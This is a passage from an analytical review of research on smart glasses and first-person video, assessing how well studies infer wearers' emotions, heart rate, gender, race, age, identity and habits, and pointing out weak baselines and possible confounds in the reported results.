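Using the scene can improve accuracy, but it also makes what the program has detected harder to determine. Zhao and colleagues give the example of feeling sad at the sight of a woman who is crying because her husband has died. A program could learn to label the wearer as sad whenever someone in view is crying. This label would often be right, but less often for a nurse who sees grieving relatives every day.

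EmoGlass (2022) recognised categories of expression from images of part of the face. It combined reports of these expressions with a diary of the wearer's activities so that the wearer could look back on the day. Gao and colleagues caution that a facial signal cannot be treated as evidence of an emotion without further modelling and reference labels. With a diary, wearers can at least compare each expression with what they remember feeling.

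### Heart rate from the eye camera

An eye camera can also pick up the wearer's pulse. With every heartbeat, small arteries under the skin expand and the amount of light that the skin reflects changes slightly. Braun, Armani and colleagues (2025), in *egoPPG*, built a program that measures this in ordinary Aria recordings. It works as follows:

1. It subtracts each eye image from the next, which leaves only what has changed.
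2. It concentrates on the skin around the eye, because the eye itself moves and blinks too much.
3. It uses the motion sensor in the glasses to give less weight to images that movement has disturbed.
4. It reconstructs the pulse wave from the remaining flicker, filters out anything slower than 30 or faster than 168 beats a minute, and finds the peaks.

Braun and colleagues tested the program on 25 people aged 19 to 32, using a chest strap to measure their true heart rate. For people outside the training data, the average error was 7.7 beats a minute. It was 5.5 beats while they watched a documentary and 12.9 while they rode an exercise bike. The cameras took 30 images a second. When the researchers kept only every third image, the error rose to 11.1 beats. For contact sensors such as the Apple Watch, they cite errors of 3.0 beats at rest and 4.6 on a bike.

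The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the true heart rate. But the average heart rate ranged from 72 beats a minute during the documentary to 113 on the bike, so a program that could only tell rest from exercise would also achieve a fairly high correlation. To detect emotion, the program would have to follow much smaller changes in someone sitting still. If a film scene raised the pulse by three beats a minute, an error of 5.5 beats could easily hide it.

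Ordinary activity also raises the heart rate, so a program that treated a faster pulse as a sign of excitement would make mistakes even if it measured the pulse perfectly. Cutting vegetables, making a sandwich and washing up raised the average heart rate to 85 beats per minute, 14 more than during the documentary.

It is also hard to tell which emotion a person is feeling from their heart rate. In egoEMOTION, predictions of the nine emotions from a chest belt that recorded the heart's electrical activity scored only 0.13, barely above random guessing. A camera that estimates the same heartbeat less accurately is unlikely to do better.

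The method can still reveal heart rates that nobody intended to record. Braun and colleagues ran their program on EgoExo4D, an existing collection of recordings of people cooking, dancing, climbing and doing other skilled activities. Adding the estimated heart rates to the first-person video raised the accuracy of guessing a person's skill level from 39.7% to 45.3%. The method needs the eye images, so an app that receives only gaze directions could not use it.

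### Head motion may give away the task

Jammot and colleagues acknowledge that head motion may reveal what people are doing instead of what they are feeling. People move differently when painting than when playing Jenga, so if most people feel content while painting, a program can correctly label most of them as content just by recognising that they are painting.

They reply that head motion predicted emotions better during the films, when everyone was sitting and watching, than during the activities, when people moved in different ways. If the program were only recognising behaviour, they argue, it should have done better during the activities.

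As printed, head motion scored 0.30 for the films and 0.22 for the activities. But the researchers may have mislabelled the columns, because the same table lists 0.40 and 0.33 for the nose sensor, which scored only 0.12 when they analysed all the tasks together. If so, head motion probably scored 0.52 for the films and 0.38 for the activities. Either way, head motion did better with the films, as the researchers say.

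But a program may be able to identify the film even if everyone sits still. All participants watched the same nine clips, so a program that recognises the clip can often infer the emotion. It might recognise some clips by their length. The amusing clip lasts 72 seconds, the sad one 46, the frightening one 45, the one meant to make people content 42, and the other five 40 each. The program's inputs included sums over the whole recording, which tend to grow with its length. An accelerometer also registers gravity, so unless the researchers removed gravity's effect, the sum of its readings would be almost proportional to the recording's length.

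The activities fit the same explanation. Disgust and fear had the highest scores, 0.75 and 0.67. The activities most likely to cause them were the jelly beans, the shortest at two minutes, and the horror game, the longest at six. This might be a coincidence, since both probably also caused strong reactions. Length also can't explain everything, because anger scored 0.68 during the films although the clip meant to cause it was as long as four others.

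Jammot and colleagues also tested the two neural networks they had tried on personality, which used the signals themselves instead of summaries of whole recordings. With the signals from the glasses, the networks scored only 0.23 and 0.22 on the nine emotions. Such low scores would be expected if the summaries had revealed the task, but they could also reflect the small sample, since neural networks often need data from more than 43 people.

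In egoEMOTION, the program was tested on people left out of its training data, but that data included other people doing the same tasks. A stricter test would leave out a task as well. For example, the program might be trained to recognise sadness in people watching a film, then tested on recognising it in someone writing a letter.

### High or low valence, arousal and dominance

The program also predicted whether each rating of valence, arousal and dominance was high or low, with Jammot and colleagues splitting the ratings at the median. Using signals from the glasses, it scored 0.78 for arousal, 0.76 for valence and 0.68 for dominance, an average of 0.74. The average was 0.70 using the belts and the finger sensor, and 0.59 for random guessing.

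Random guessing is too easy a comparison here, because participants reported high arousal in most tasks. During the activities, every signal scored exactly 0.83 for arousal, whether it came from the pupils, the blinks or the breathing belt. Such different sensors would hardly agree so closely unless the program was ignoring them and always answering "high". If 71% of the ratings were high, that answer would have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1:

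F1 = 2 × 0.71 × 1 / (0.71 + 1) = 0.83

The same reasoning gives a rough majority baseline for all the tasks together. If the random guesses were "high" as often as the ratings were, their F1 score roughly equals the share of high ratings. The random scores were 0.64 for arousal, 0.55 for valence and 0.57 for dominance, so under this assumption always answering "high" would score about 0.78, 0.71 and 0.73.

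These three numbers average 0.74, the same as the average for the glasses. The estimate assumes that the F1 scores refer to the "high" class, as is common in two-class tasks. If so, the glasses beat the majority baseline only for valence, and by about 0.05. The result for nine emotions is therefore better evidence that the signals contain useful information, despite the doubts about head motion.

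### EmoGaze and the smallest eye movements

The eye moves slightly even during a fixation. It makes tiny jumps (microsaccades), wanders slowly (drift), and trembles at roughly 40 to 100 cycles a second (tremor). *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes EmoGaze, a system that estimates emotion from these movements.

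Shen and colleagues argue that the movements are harder to fake than a facial expression because they are involuntary. They cite research in which microsaccades became larger and more frequent with arousal. But microsaccades also change with mental effort, and drift changes with what a person sees and attends to. The link to particular emotions is also not entirely clear. Shen and colleagues describe drift as more pronounced in sadness, but in their 14-person pilot, all three movements were weaker in sadness.

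In the main experiment, 60 volunteers aged 18 to 73 wore custom-made glasses with a camera for each eye. They first looked at a fixed point while Shen and colleagues tried to evoke joy, pleasure, sadness or anger with film clips and other material. Later, the volunteers read news articles on a phone or watched short videos. After each trial, they rated their mood and arousal and chose one of the four emotions. The researchers discarded samples in which the chosen emotion contradicted the ratings.

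This makes the task easier than it would be in everyday life. The program never had to recognise fear, disgust or a neutral state, or deal with people who gave contradictory answers about how they felt.

Without any data from the person being tested, EmoGaze had an F1 score of 75.5%. Random guessing among four about equally common emotions would score around 25%. The score rose when the program could also learn from some of that person's own recordings:

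| Share of the person's data used for calibration | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5% |
| 1% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 81.4% |
| 10% | 83.6% |
| 20% | 84.2% |

Each person contributed about 45 one-second samples on average, so ten per cent is four or five seconds, or about one second for each emotion. One per cent is less than half a sample, so it is unclear what the program learned from in that test. If the calibration samples came from the same clips as the test samples, the program could also have learned how the person's eyes moved during a particular clip. The improvement would then be weak evidence of how well the program would recognise the same emotion on another day.

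EmoGaze was more accurate for the two-thirds of volunteers who had acting experience. Shen and colleagues suggest that actors are better at managing and reproducing emotions. If so, the signals are at least partly under voluntary control, which weakens the claim that people cannot fake them.

#### Whether the camera can see them

EmoGaze takes 500 images a second, which is enough to record the tremor. A camera has to take more than two images per cycle to record a regular oscillation, and EmoGaze takes at least five. The eye cameras in egoEMOTION took only 90 images a second, so they could record almost none of the tremor.

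Resolution is a bigger problem. The cameras record at 360p, so each picture is 360 pixels high. Suppose this covers 36 millimetres of the face. When the eye turns by one degree, the pupil moves about 0.2 millimetres, or two pixels. Shen and colleagues say they can detect movements smaller than 0.05 degrees, which is a tenth of a pixel in this example. That is plausible, because software can average over many points along the edge of the pupil. It would be enough to detect most microsaccades, which can be almost a degree in size.

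Tremor is much smaller, usually around a hundredth of a degree or less, which would be about a fiftieth of a pixel.

To show that they had recorded real tremor, Shen and colleagues compared people's eyes with a stationary artificial eye. The people's eyes produced a signal about 100 times as strong, with a peak of around 0.01 square degrees per hertz. This unit describes how much movement there is at each frequency. If the signal was that strong across the whole range from 40 to 100 hertz, the typical movement would be:

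√(0.01 × 60) ≈ 0.8 degrees

Even if the peak was only one hertz wide, the movement would be about 0.1 degrees, roughly ten times too large for tremor. So the comparison suggests that the camera detected something beyond its own noise, but probably not tremor. In a person, the eyelids, changes in the pupil or shaking of the glasses could produce such a signal, and all three were absent with the artificial eye. The signal might even vary with emotion, but if it came from one of these sources, the physiological explanation for EmoGaze would be wrong.

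This matters because the result depends on the supposed tremor. Microsaccades and drift alone gave an F1 score of only 54.6%, lower than the 62.1% from ordinary measures such as fixation length, pupil size and saccade size. Adding tremor to microsaccades and drift raised their score by 21 percentage points, although tremor on its own was the weakest of the three signals, at 41.1%. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to synergy between the movements. That is possible, but such a large gain from the signal that is hardest to measure needs independent replication.

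The test conditions were also favourable. Accuracy fell when people were running and in loud noise. The lighting tests took place indoors at 110 to 300 lux, and Shen and colleagues expect direct sunlight, at 10,000 lux or more, to overwhelm the infrared cameras.

### Whether each emotion has its own bodily signs

EMO and EMOShip use a list of basic emotions that goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. Recognising anger from an eye image depends on angry people tending to look alike. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes that emotions have such fixed signs. According to her theory of constructed emotion (2017), which Shen and colleagues summarise, people construct emotions from basic bodily states and context, and the result varies from person to person.

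For example, one person may shout when angry, another may go quiet, and a third may smile because they are angry at their boss. A racing heart could come from fear before an exam or excitement before a concert. If Barrett is right, better cameras will not solve the problem, because anger has no distinct bodily pattern for them to detect.

One response is to predict only valence and arousal instead of naming emotions. Barrett's theory allows for this, since it treats both as basic bodily states. But Jammot and colleagues point out that fear, sadness, disgust and anger can all be unpleasant and highly arousing, so a program that predicts only these two dimensions cannot tell them apart. In egoEMOTION, predicting arousal from the glasses may also have worked no better than always answering "high".

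Shen and colleagues respond with personal calibration. If anger looks different in different people but stays much the same within one person, a program can learn how each wearer shows it. The improvement from 75.5% to 83.6% fits this idea. But emotions may also depend on context. A person's anger at a news article may differ from their anger in traffic, and a few seconds from one experiment cannot show whether calibration in one situation works in another. Shen and colleagues accept that EmoGaze would need to take more account of context and should be tested over weeks or months.

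EMOShip already accounts for some of the context by analysing the scene. This helps when the cause of an emotion is visible, such as a child playing with their parents, but less when the cause is a memory, a worry or an event before the recording began.

Defenders of emotion recognition can also reasonably argue that a program doesn't need a perfect sign of an emotion, only a pattern that is more common in that emotion than in others. The score of 0.46 on unseen people seems to support this argument, but it is also compatible with Barrett's theory. Tasks that made most participants feel the same way may also have made them move and look in similar ways, and a program could learn these similarities without any general sign of sadness or fear. Testing the program on tasks that are not in the training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

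### What a self-report can confirm

Both egoEMOTION and EmoGaze treat participants' own reports after each task as the correct answer. For feelings, this is probably better than using an annotator's judgment or the emotion a clip was meant to produce. A high score means that the program often agrees with what the wearer would say if asked.

People's reports of their own emotions depend on memory and on how they interpret the question. Jammot and colleagues told participants to report what they really felt rather than what seemed correct. Some may still have reported what they thought they should feel, since the expected reaction to a news report on a dog groomer abusing dogs is obvious.

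A single answer also hides changes over time. Six minutes of Slenderman could include boredom, tension, shock and relief, but the program is trained on only one label for all of it, which Jammot and colleagues list as a limitation. EmoGaze has the same problem because it outputs a guess for every second, while participants reported their emotions only once per trial. Even if the label is right for the trial as a whole, researchers cannot use it to confirm the guess for a particular second.

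The labels also leave out mixed feelings. Someone who reports 40% fear, 30% excitement and 30% amusement gets the same label as someone who reports 100% fear, so an answer of "excited" counts as wrong for both.

To get more precise timing, Jammot and colleagues suggest analysing the facial expressions that a webcam recorded during the experiment. This could show when an expression changed, perhaps to within a fraction of a second. But a polite smile could be mislabelled as amusement.

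## The wearer's gender, race and age from first-person video

On glasses without an eye camera, guesses about the wearer rely mainly on the outward camera, which almost never films the wearer's face. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models without special training could still identify the wearer's gender in up to 73% of clips and their race in up to 65%. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 61% of clips for gender and 54% for race. For age, the best model was right in 80% of clips, the same as always giving the most common answer.

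### What gives the wearer away

First-person video shows the wearer's hands more than any other part of the body. In good conditions, a photograph of a hand is enough to guess gender quite reliably. Afifi's *11K Hands* (2017) used pictures of 190 people's hands on a white background, and every classifier did better with the backs of hands than with palms. Matkowski and Kong's *Gender and Ethnicity Classification based on Palmprint and Palmar Hand Images* (2020) reports the best results as 97.3% for backs and 94.2% for palms. The difference matters for glasses because people mostly see the backs of their own hands while they work.

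Matkowski and Kong used a messier dataset of 7,881 palm pictures from the internet, showing 1,093 people. When tested on people who weren't in the training data, their best network was 88.1% accurate for gender, compared with about 61% for always guessing the more common gender. For ethnicity, classified as Asian, Black or White, the best accuracy was 81.1%, and the most common class made up about half of the pictures. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the palm, gender accuracy fell to 80%, so the fingers and the outline of the hand must carry some of the information. Sleeves and other things in the background probably helped too, since the networks guessed gender slightly better with the background left in.

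Hands in first-person video are harder to classify because they blur, hold tools and leave the picture. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the photographs from *11K Hands* and ran it on hands cut out of first-person video. It guessed gender correctly in only 45.3% of clips, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They attribute this to the difference between tidy photographs and everyday footage. Hands in video may still be informative, because the researchers found that the wearer's hands stood out among the parts of the picture that most affected a general-purpose model's answer.

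Hands can also help to recognise a particular person. Tsutsui, Fu and Crandall (2020), in *Whose hand is this?*, trained a network on first-person clips of 50 people gesturing indoors and tested it on clips of the same people outdoors. The table shows how often it picked the right person:

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Silhouette of the hands | 11.1% |
| Silhouette and skin texture | 14.2% |
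| Silhouette, skin texture and skin colour | 18.5% |
| All of these and the hands' 3D shape | 19.5% |
| Unedited colour video, including the background | 6.3% |
| Random guessing | 2.0% |

The network did much worse with the unedited video than with the colour pictures of hands, even though the video contained more information. It had apparently learned to recognise the backgrounds of the training clips, where, for example, the same doll appeared in several videos of one person. Those backgrounds were no help outdoors. *Person Identification from Egocentric Human-Object Interactions using 3D Hand Pose* (2025) cautions that even the result without a background may not hold up in other lighting, because colour and texture change with the light.

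Published first-person video may still show the wearer's hands after much other personal information has been removed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of recordings of skilled work for training robots, omits sound, location, the contributors' names and other people's faces. Its list of removed information does not include the wearer's hands, and a robot could hardly learn manual work without seeing them.

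#### Surroundings and camera movement

The surroundings and the style of filming provide weaker clues. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models guess personal details about the people who filmed 508 everyday videos, 23% of them first-person. One model classified a videographer as female because of slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water, a style it associated with women. A guess like this relies on a stereotype and will be wrong for any man who films the same way.

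Accuracy at inferring gender was about 24 percentage points higher in videos that showed a person most of the time than in videos that rarely did. Footage from glasses is probably closer to the second group, because the wearer is out of shot.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right about the wearer's gender in 88% of the videos for which it gave an answer, while human volunteers were right in 67%. The volunteers answered for every video, but the model declined to answer for 57% of them, so it was right for only about 38% of all the videos. Zhang and colleagues describe the best models, including this one, as superhuman, but comparing 88% with 67% is not fair because the model may have answered mainly for the easy videos.

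The picture sways with the wearer's head. Hoshen and Peleg (2014), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, used this movement to recognise people from a few seconds of walking. They were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing. Hand movements can also identify the wearer across different activities, according to the survey *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023).

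Whether movement reveals gender is less clear. In the audit by Khan and colleagues, a model that recognised people well by their walk contained almost no usable information about their gender. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the frames of their videos, which destroys most information about movement, gender accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 88.9%. Li and colleagues, however, found that trained models guessed better when they could use the order of the frames.

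### How EgoPrivacy works

EgoPrivacy combines two existing datasets that each contain first-person and third-person video of the same people. The larger one is Ego-Exo4D, the collection of skilled activities that Braun and colleagues used to estimate heart rates. Li and colleagues use 5,625 of its clips, recorded at 131 places by 839 people (elsewhere in the paper they give 819 or 740). Each first-person recording comes with footage from about four cameras that filmed the wearer at the same time. The smaller dataset, Charades-Ego, supplies 4,000 clips of everyday activities that 112 people recorded in their homes.

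Few participants had reported their own gender, race and age, so the researchers paid annotators to judge these from the third-person footage. Five annotators watched three or four videos of each person and chose between female and male; Asian, Black and White; and young, middle-aged and senior. The researchers left out other racial categories because few participants belonged to them. They also discarded labels with a confidence below 80%, which probably made the test easier by removing some of the people who were hardest to classify. The scores measure how often a model's predictions from first-person video match the annotators' labels.

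Li and colleagues consider four things that might help someone who wants to learn about a wearer:

- an existing AI model, used without further training;
- labelled videos of other people, on which to train a model;
- a pool of third-person footage in which the wearer may appear;
- knowing that several first-person clips come from the same person, for instance because one account posted them (pooling clips is covered under combining sensors).

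For the third of these, the researchers give the example of a student who posts first-person videos online. Someone with access to the school's surveillance cameras could then search their footage for the student.

### Gender, race and age without extra training

Two sizes of VideoLLaMA2, a vision-language model, gave the best results without extra training. The table compares them with the majority baseline on Ego-Exo4D.

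| | Majority baseline | VideoLLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | VideoLLaMA2, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.74% | **73.15%** | 70.03% |
| Race | 54.17% | 53.97% | **65.36%** |
| Age | 79.48% | 47.08% | **79.64%** |

Always guessing the most common gender would be wrong in about 39 of 100 clips, and the smaller model was wrong in 27. For race, the larger model reduced the errors from 46 to 35. Both models improved on always guessing the most common answer, but they still made more than two-thirds as many errors.

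For age, the best model beat the baseline by 0.16 percentage points. That is only about two clips, because the paper's chance level of 0.09% for picking out one particular clip implies a test set of about 1,100. The models learned almost nothing about age, but it looks like their greatest success because Li and colleagues mostly compare their results with random guessing, which would be right about age a third of the time. About four in five clips belong to the same age class, so a test with similar numbers of clips in each class would be needed to find out whether the models can estimate age at all.

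The gains for gender and race are unlikely to be luck. The test clips probably came from about 175 people, since the chance level for identity is 0.57%. With that many people, chance would typically shift a score by three or four points, and the gains are 12 and 11 points. But these are the best results from six untrained models, and the model that did best on gender was slightly below the baseline on race and far below it on age. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, fell below the baseline on all three.

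It is also uncertain which clues the models used. If more men than women were filmed playing a certain sport, a model could beat the gender baseline by recognising the sport. That model's guesses would be much less useful when the wearer is cooking or shopping.

VideoLLaMA2 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Two follow-up studies from 2026 tested stronger models on recognising the wearer, but not on inferring gender, race or age. EgoPrivacy's scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models could do.

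### What training adds, and whether it transfers

Li and colleagues then trained four models on labelled clips from Ego-Exo4D and tested them on clips from other people. The best trained model reached 72.0% for race, about seven points more than the best model without this training. Training did not help with gender, where the best trained model scored 71.8%, slightly less than the smaller VideoLLaMA2 scored without it.

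Part of the improvement for race may come from the recording sites. Ego-Exo4D was filmed in 13 cities around the world, and the researchers put different people, but not necessarily different places, in the training and test sets. If most participants filmed in a particular kitchen were Asian, a model could learn to predict "Asian" from the kitchen itself. This would work for other participants in the same kitchen but fail elsewhere.

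Charades-Ego is a stricter test because none of the models was trained on it. For each attribute, the table gives the best score among the four trained models and the score of the larger VideoLLaMA2.

| | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model on Ego-Exo4D | 71.8% | 72.0% | 80.7% |
| Best trained model on Charades-Ego | 56.3% | 63.7% | 29.7% |
| Untrained VideoLLaMA2 on Ego-Exo4D | 70.0% | 65.4% | 79.6% |
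| Untrained VideoLLaMA2 on Charades-Ego | 73.7% | 66.6% | 32.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training made the models fit one dataset too closely, while untrained models kept their performance. VideoLLaMA2 kept its performance for gender and race, but its accuracy for age fell by 47 points.

The trained models probably went wrong by learning to name the most common age class in Ego-Exo4D, which is much rarer in Charades-Ego. All four scored exactly 29.70% for age on Charades-Ego, which is hard to explain unless each gave the same answer for every clip. Three of the four also had identical age scores on Ego-Exo4D, 79.73%.

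The paper does not report a majority baseline for Charades-Ego, so it is impossible to say how much of the 73.7% result for gender comes from the video.

### Matching the video to third-person footage

Guessing is much easier when the video shows the person. The larger VideoLLaMA2 identified gender correctly in 91.6% of third-person clips from Ego-Exo4D. Li and colleagues therefore tried to find third-person footage of the wearer and use it to improve the guess from the first-person video.

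The researchers trained a network to turn first-person and third-person video into embeddings, placing clips of the same person close together. For each new first-person clip, the network finds the third-person clips with the most similar embeddings. A model predicts the gender, race and age of the people in those clips, and the researchers combine these predictions with the one from the first-person clip.

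The largest improvement for gender was from 63.9% to 79.0%. The paper reports this gain as 16 points, but the two scores differ by 15. The best untrained model started higher and improved less, from 73.2% to 79.5%. For race, the highest score after matching was 75.6%. For age, it was 81.9%, only about two points above the majority baseline.

The best network's top match was the wearer only 50.3% of the time, but had the same gender as the wearer 82.2% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that the network groups people with similar attributes, so a wrong match can still give the right gender.

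This seems to be correct, but the effect is smaller than the two percentages suggest. Whenever the network finds the right person, the gender matches automatically. If both figures come from the same network, that accounts for 50.3 of the 82.2 points, and the share of wrong matches with the right gender is:

(82.2 − 50.3) / (100 − 50.3) ≈ 64%

Given the proportions in the dataset, two randomly chosen people would have the same gender about 52% of the time. Wrong matches share the wearer's race about 66% of the time, compared with at most 50% for random pairs by the same calculation. They share the wearer's age 69% of the time, barely more than the roughly 65% to 67% for random pairs.

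As with the eye-movement embeddings that revealed gender, the likely reason is that features which help distinguish people, here perhaps hand size or skin colour, also bring similar people close together. The network may also group people who do the same activity or were filmed in the same place.

The test conditions favour this method because the pool contains the wearer, often filmed from a few metres away during the same activity. Someone searching a city's surveillance footage would have far more people to choose from and might have no recording of the wearer.

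#### Finding the wearer in a crowd

If another camera took a picture at the same moment, geometry can identify the wearer more directly than looking for similar people. EgoRay, the system in *Who Is Ego?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares the first-person and third-person pictures to estimate where the first-person camera was. The wearer must be the person at that position.

A version of EgoRay without training for this task picked the right person 78.0% of the time on an earlier benchmark, compared with 52.9% for the previous system, which had been trained on that dataset. Jin and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, in which a person, robot, vehicle or animal may carry the camera. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect system gets 100. On questions from settings unlike its training data, the trained version of EgoRay scored 75.8 and GPT-6 Astra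 scored 54.5. In a separate comparison on fewer questions, EgoRay scored 78.6 and Claude Opus scored 62.1.

Jin and colleagues did not try to guess anyone's gender, race or age. But once a system has found the wearer in a third-person picture, the wearer's face and body may be visible, so being behind the camera no longer hides them. The system needs a picture of the wearer taken at the same time as the first-person video, which a bystander's phone or a surveillance camera could provide.

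### Recognising the same wearer or place

EgoPrivacy also tests whether a model can find other videos of the same person, place or moment. The model ranks candidate clips by their similarity to a first-person clip, and the top-1 hit rate is the share of attempts in which the top-ranked clip is correct.

| What the model has to find | Chance | Best untrained model | Best trained model | Best trained model on Charades-Ego |
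|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wearer in first-person video | 0.57% | 4.9% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| Same wearer in third-person video | 0.57% | 7.3% | 50.3% | 45.3% |
| Same place | Not reported | 28.6% | 89.2% | No labels |
| Same moment in third-person video | 0.09% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

The first three columns of numbers are for Ego-Exo4D. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that models can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70–80% accuracy "even in zero-shot settings", meaning without extra training. Their results support this only for gender. Without extra training, most models were close to chance at recognising the wearer, and the best was right less than 5% of the time across first-person clips. They were also much weaker than trained models at recognising places. Li and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses in the body of the paper.

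After training, the results are impressive, and unlike the guesses about gender and age, they largely carry over to Charades-Ego. But the network chose among clips from only about 175 people in Ego-Exo4D, and its hit rate would probably fall if there were thousands. A match shows only that two clips probably have the same wearer, so it can identify someone only if one of the clips is already linked to their name.

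The network may be recognising the place instead of the person. Li and colleagues count a match between any two clips of the same wearer as correct, even if both were filmed in the same room. In Charades-Ego, people filmed in their own homes, so a network that recognises someone's sofa can find their other videos without using their hands or movements. The experiment by Tsutsui and colleagues suggests that networks readily identify wearers by their surroundings. Recognising a home would still let a company link videos filmed there, but it would not help to recognise the same wearer on a train.

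Newer models can recognise a wearer to some extent without being trained for it, if they get help organising the evidence. Xue, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models*, gave models several clips from one wearer and asked whether a new clip came from the same person, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55.7%, Gemma 4 55.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 51.5% when the clips were simply placed in the prompt.

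The researchers then had each model build up notes about the wearer's appearance, belongings and habits, with a picture or short video attached to each note. To judge a new clip, the model read the notes, then looked at the pictures or videos attached to those that seemed relevant. This raised Gemini's score to 72.8% and Gemma's to 61.6%, while GPT-5.4-mini reached only 53.8%.

Gemini scored 55.3% with the notes but without the pictures and videos, no better than before. A written description such as "short nails, black phone" fits many people, so the model probably needs to compare images of the hands and phones. Xue and colleagues want assistants to recognise their owners, for example to notice when someone else puts on the glasses. An assistant that keeps notes, pictures and videos for this purpose also has a detailed description of its owner.

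## Habits and lifestyle from what the camera sees

The notes that helped Gemini recognise a wearer also described that person's habits. Habits can be easier to infer than gender or age, because the outward camera may film the behaviour itself, such as making coffee or opening a pill box. In *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the best model correctly answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions about people's habits. In *EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out questions that AI models could answer without seeing the video, no model got more than half right. There is much weaker support for guesses about why someone has a habit, such as their health, religion or income.

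### From video to a routine

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoLife*, built a system that turns a week of video into a searchable record. Six volunteers shared a house and wore Aria glasses for about eight hours a day. The system works as follows:

1. A model describes each 30-second clip in words, using both picture and sound. The caption might mention a kitchen, a cup and someone pouring coffee.
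2. Software stores each caption with its date and time, and a language model adds hourly and daily summaries.
3. When someone asks a question, the system uses the summaries to pick a likely day and hour, then retrieves the three most relevant clips.
4. A language model answers from those clips.

A program also has to compare entries across days to find a habit. If "pours coffee" appears on five mornings between 8:00 and 8:30, the wearer probably has a routine. *MEMORA* (2026) bases its questions about habits on counts of actions and recurring sequences, and requires times and recordings as evidence. In principle, the same procedure works for meals, smoking, exercise, shopping, worship and medication, as long as the captions mention them.

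Captions often leave things out or get them wrong. Yang and colleagues had the same model answer questions from two sets of captions. It was right 36.0% of the time with automatic captions and 45.5% with captions based on human narration. Even with the better captions, it got more than half of the answers wrong, perhaps partly because three clips contain only 90 seconds of video. That could be enough to find an object, but not to establish a habit such as what someone usually has for breakfast.

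### What a week of entries can support

A habit is a summary of events in the log. A trait such as "vegetarian" or "Muslim" is an explanation for those events, and the log may be compatible with several explanations. Suppose a pair of glasses recorded 25 of someone's 112 waking hours in a week, and every entry is correct:

| Log entries | What they support | What they do not support |
|---|---|---|
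| Takes tablets from a pill box at about 8:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday | Handled tablets on three mornings | Takes medicine every day; has a chronic illness |
| Eats in a canteen on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, with no meat visible | Had three lunches without visible meat | Is vegetarian |
| Puts beer and nappies in a supermarket basket on Tuesday | Shopped for beer and nappies | Drinks alcohol; has a baby |
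| Runs on a treadmill on Thursday | Exercised once | Exercises regularly |
| Spends 40 minutes in a mosque on Friday | Visited a mosque | Is Muslim |
| Holds a lit cigarette on Saturday | Held a cigarette once | Is a smoker |
| No recording on Sunday | Nothing | Stayed at home |

The tablets could be vitamins, and the beer could be for a guest. The visit to the mosque makes it more likely, perhaps much more likely, that the wearer is Muslim, but tourists, electricians and wedding guests go to mosques too. Visits every Friday for two months would establish a habit and rule out tourism, but the wearer could still be someone who drives their father there.

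Gaps in the recording also affect some habits more than others. If the 25 hours fell at random times, the camera would almost certainly record something the wearer does five times a day, but it would miss a brief weekly event nearly four times in five. A log like this is therefore better evidence that someone drinks a lot of coffee than that they never go to church.

### Detecting meals and drinks

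Researchers have tested eating and drinking far more thoroughly than the other habits, usually to help people monitor their diet. None of the studies described here measures how reliably a wearable camera detects smoking, worship or medication use.

In *Integrated image and sensor-based food intake detection in free-living*, 30 people wore a device with a camera and a motion sensor for two days each. One program looked for food and drink in the images, another for chewing movements, and a third combined their results. In everyday life, the combined method detected 94.6% of eating episodes, with a precision of 70.5% and an F1 score of 80.8%.

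At the published rates, the system's log can be misleading. If someone eats four times a day, or 28 times a week, the system would find about 26 of those episodes and add about 11 that never happened. The log would still show that the person usually has breakfast at 8:00, but it would record more than five eating episodes a day.

*A Scoping Review of Sensor-Based Capture of Eating and Drinking Occasions* describes a camera combined with a heat sensor, which 36 people wore for up to 14 days. The system had an F1 score of 89%. Looking for an object in the hand as well as a movement towards the mouth improved the score by at least 34%, because people also touch their faces when they aren't eating. The system could recognise a meal within 90 seconds but could miss a single piece of chocolate. Another system in the review, tested on ten people for three days, scored 70%.

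That second system had a camera pointing up at the wearer's face. A camera on glasses points away from the face, so it can film the plate and the approaching fork but normally not the mouth. As a result, serving food to a child could look much like starting a meal.

Recognising what someone consumes adds another source of error. *Vision-Based Methods for Food and Fluid Intake Monitoring* describes a system combining glasses, a smartwatch and a phone that detected drinking with 85.6% accuracy and classified the liquid with 84% accuracy. If the errors were independent, the system would get both right about 72% of the time. To identify the kind of drinking habit that matters to an insurer, it would also have to distinguish beer from alcohol-free beer.

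Cameras can also miss meals, so a missing entry in a camera's log is poor evidence that someone skipped dinner. In *Home-Based Monitoring of Eating in Adolescents*, a wearable camera recorded fewer evening eating episodes than a sensor that measured chewing-muscle activity. The camera's overall accuracy was still above 80% because it rarely reported eating when there was none.

### Questions about days or months of video

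Three collections of first-person video include questions about habits:

| | EgoLife | EgoMemReason | EgoMonth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People filmed | 6 | The same 6 | 20 |
| Period | 7 days | 7 days | 20 to 120 days |
| Habit questions tested | 61 | 100 | 138 |
| Best score | 45.9% | 50% and 48% | 84.8% |
| Random guessing | Not reported | 19% | 25% |

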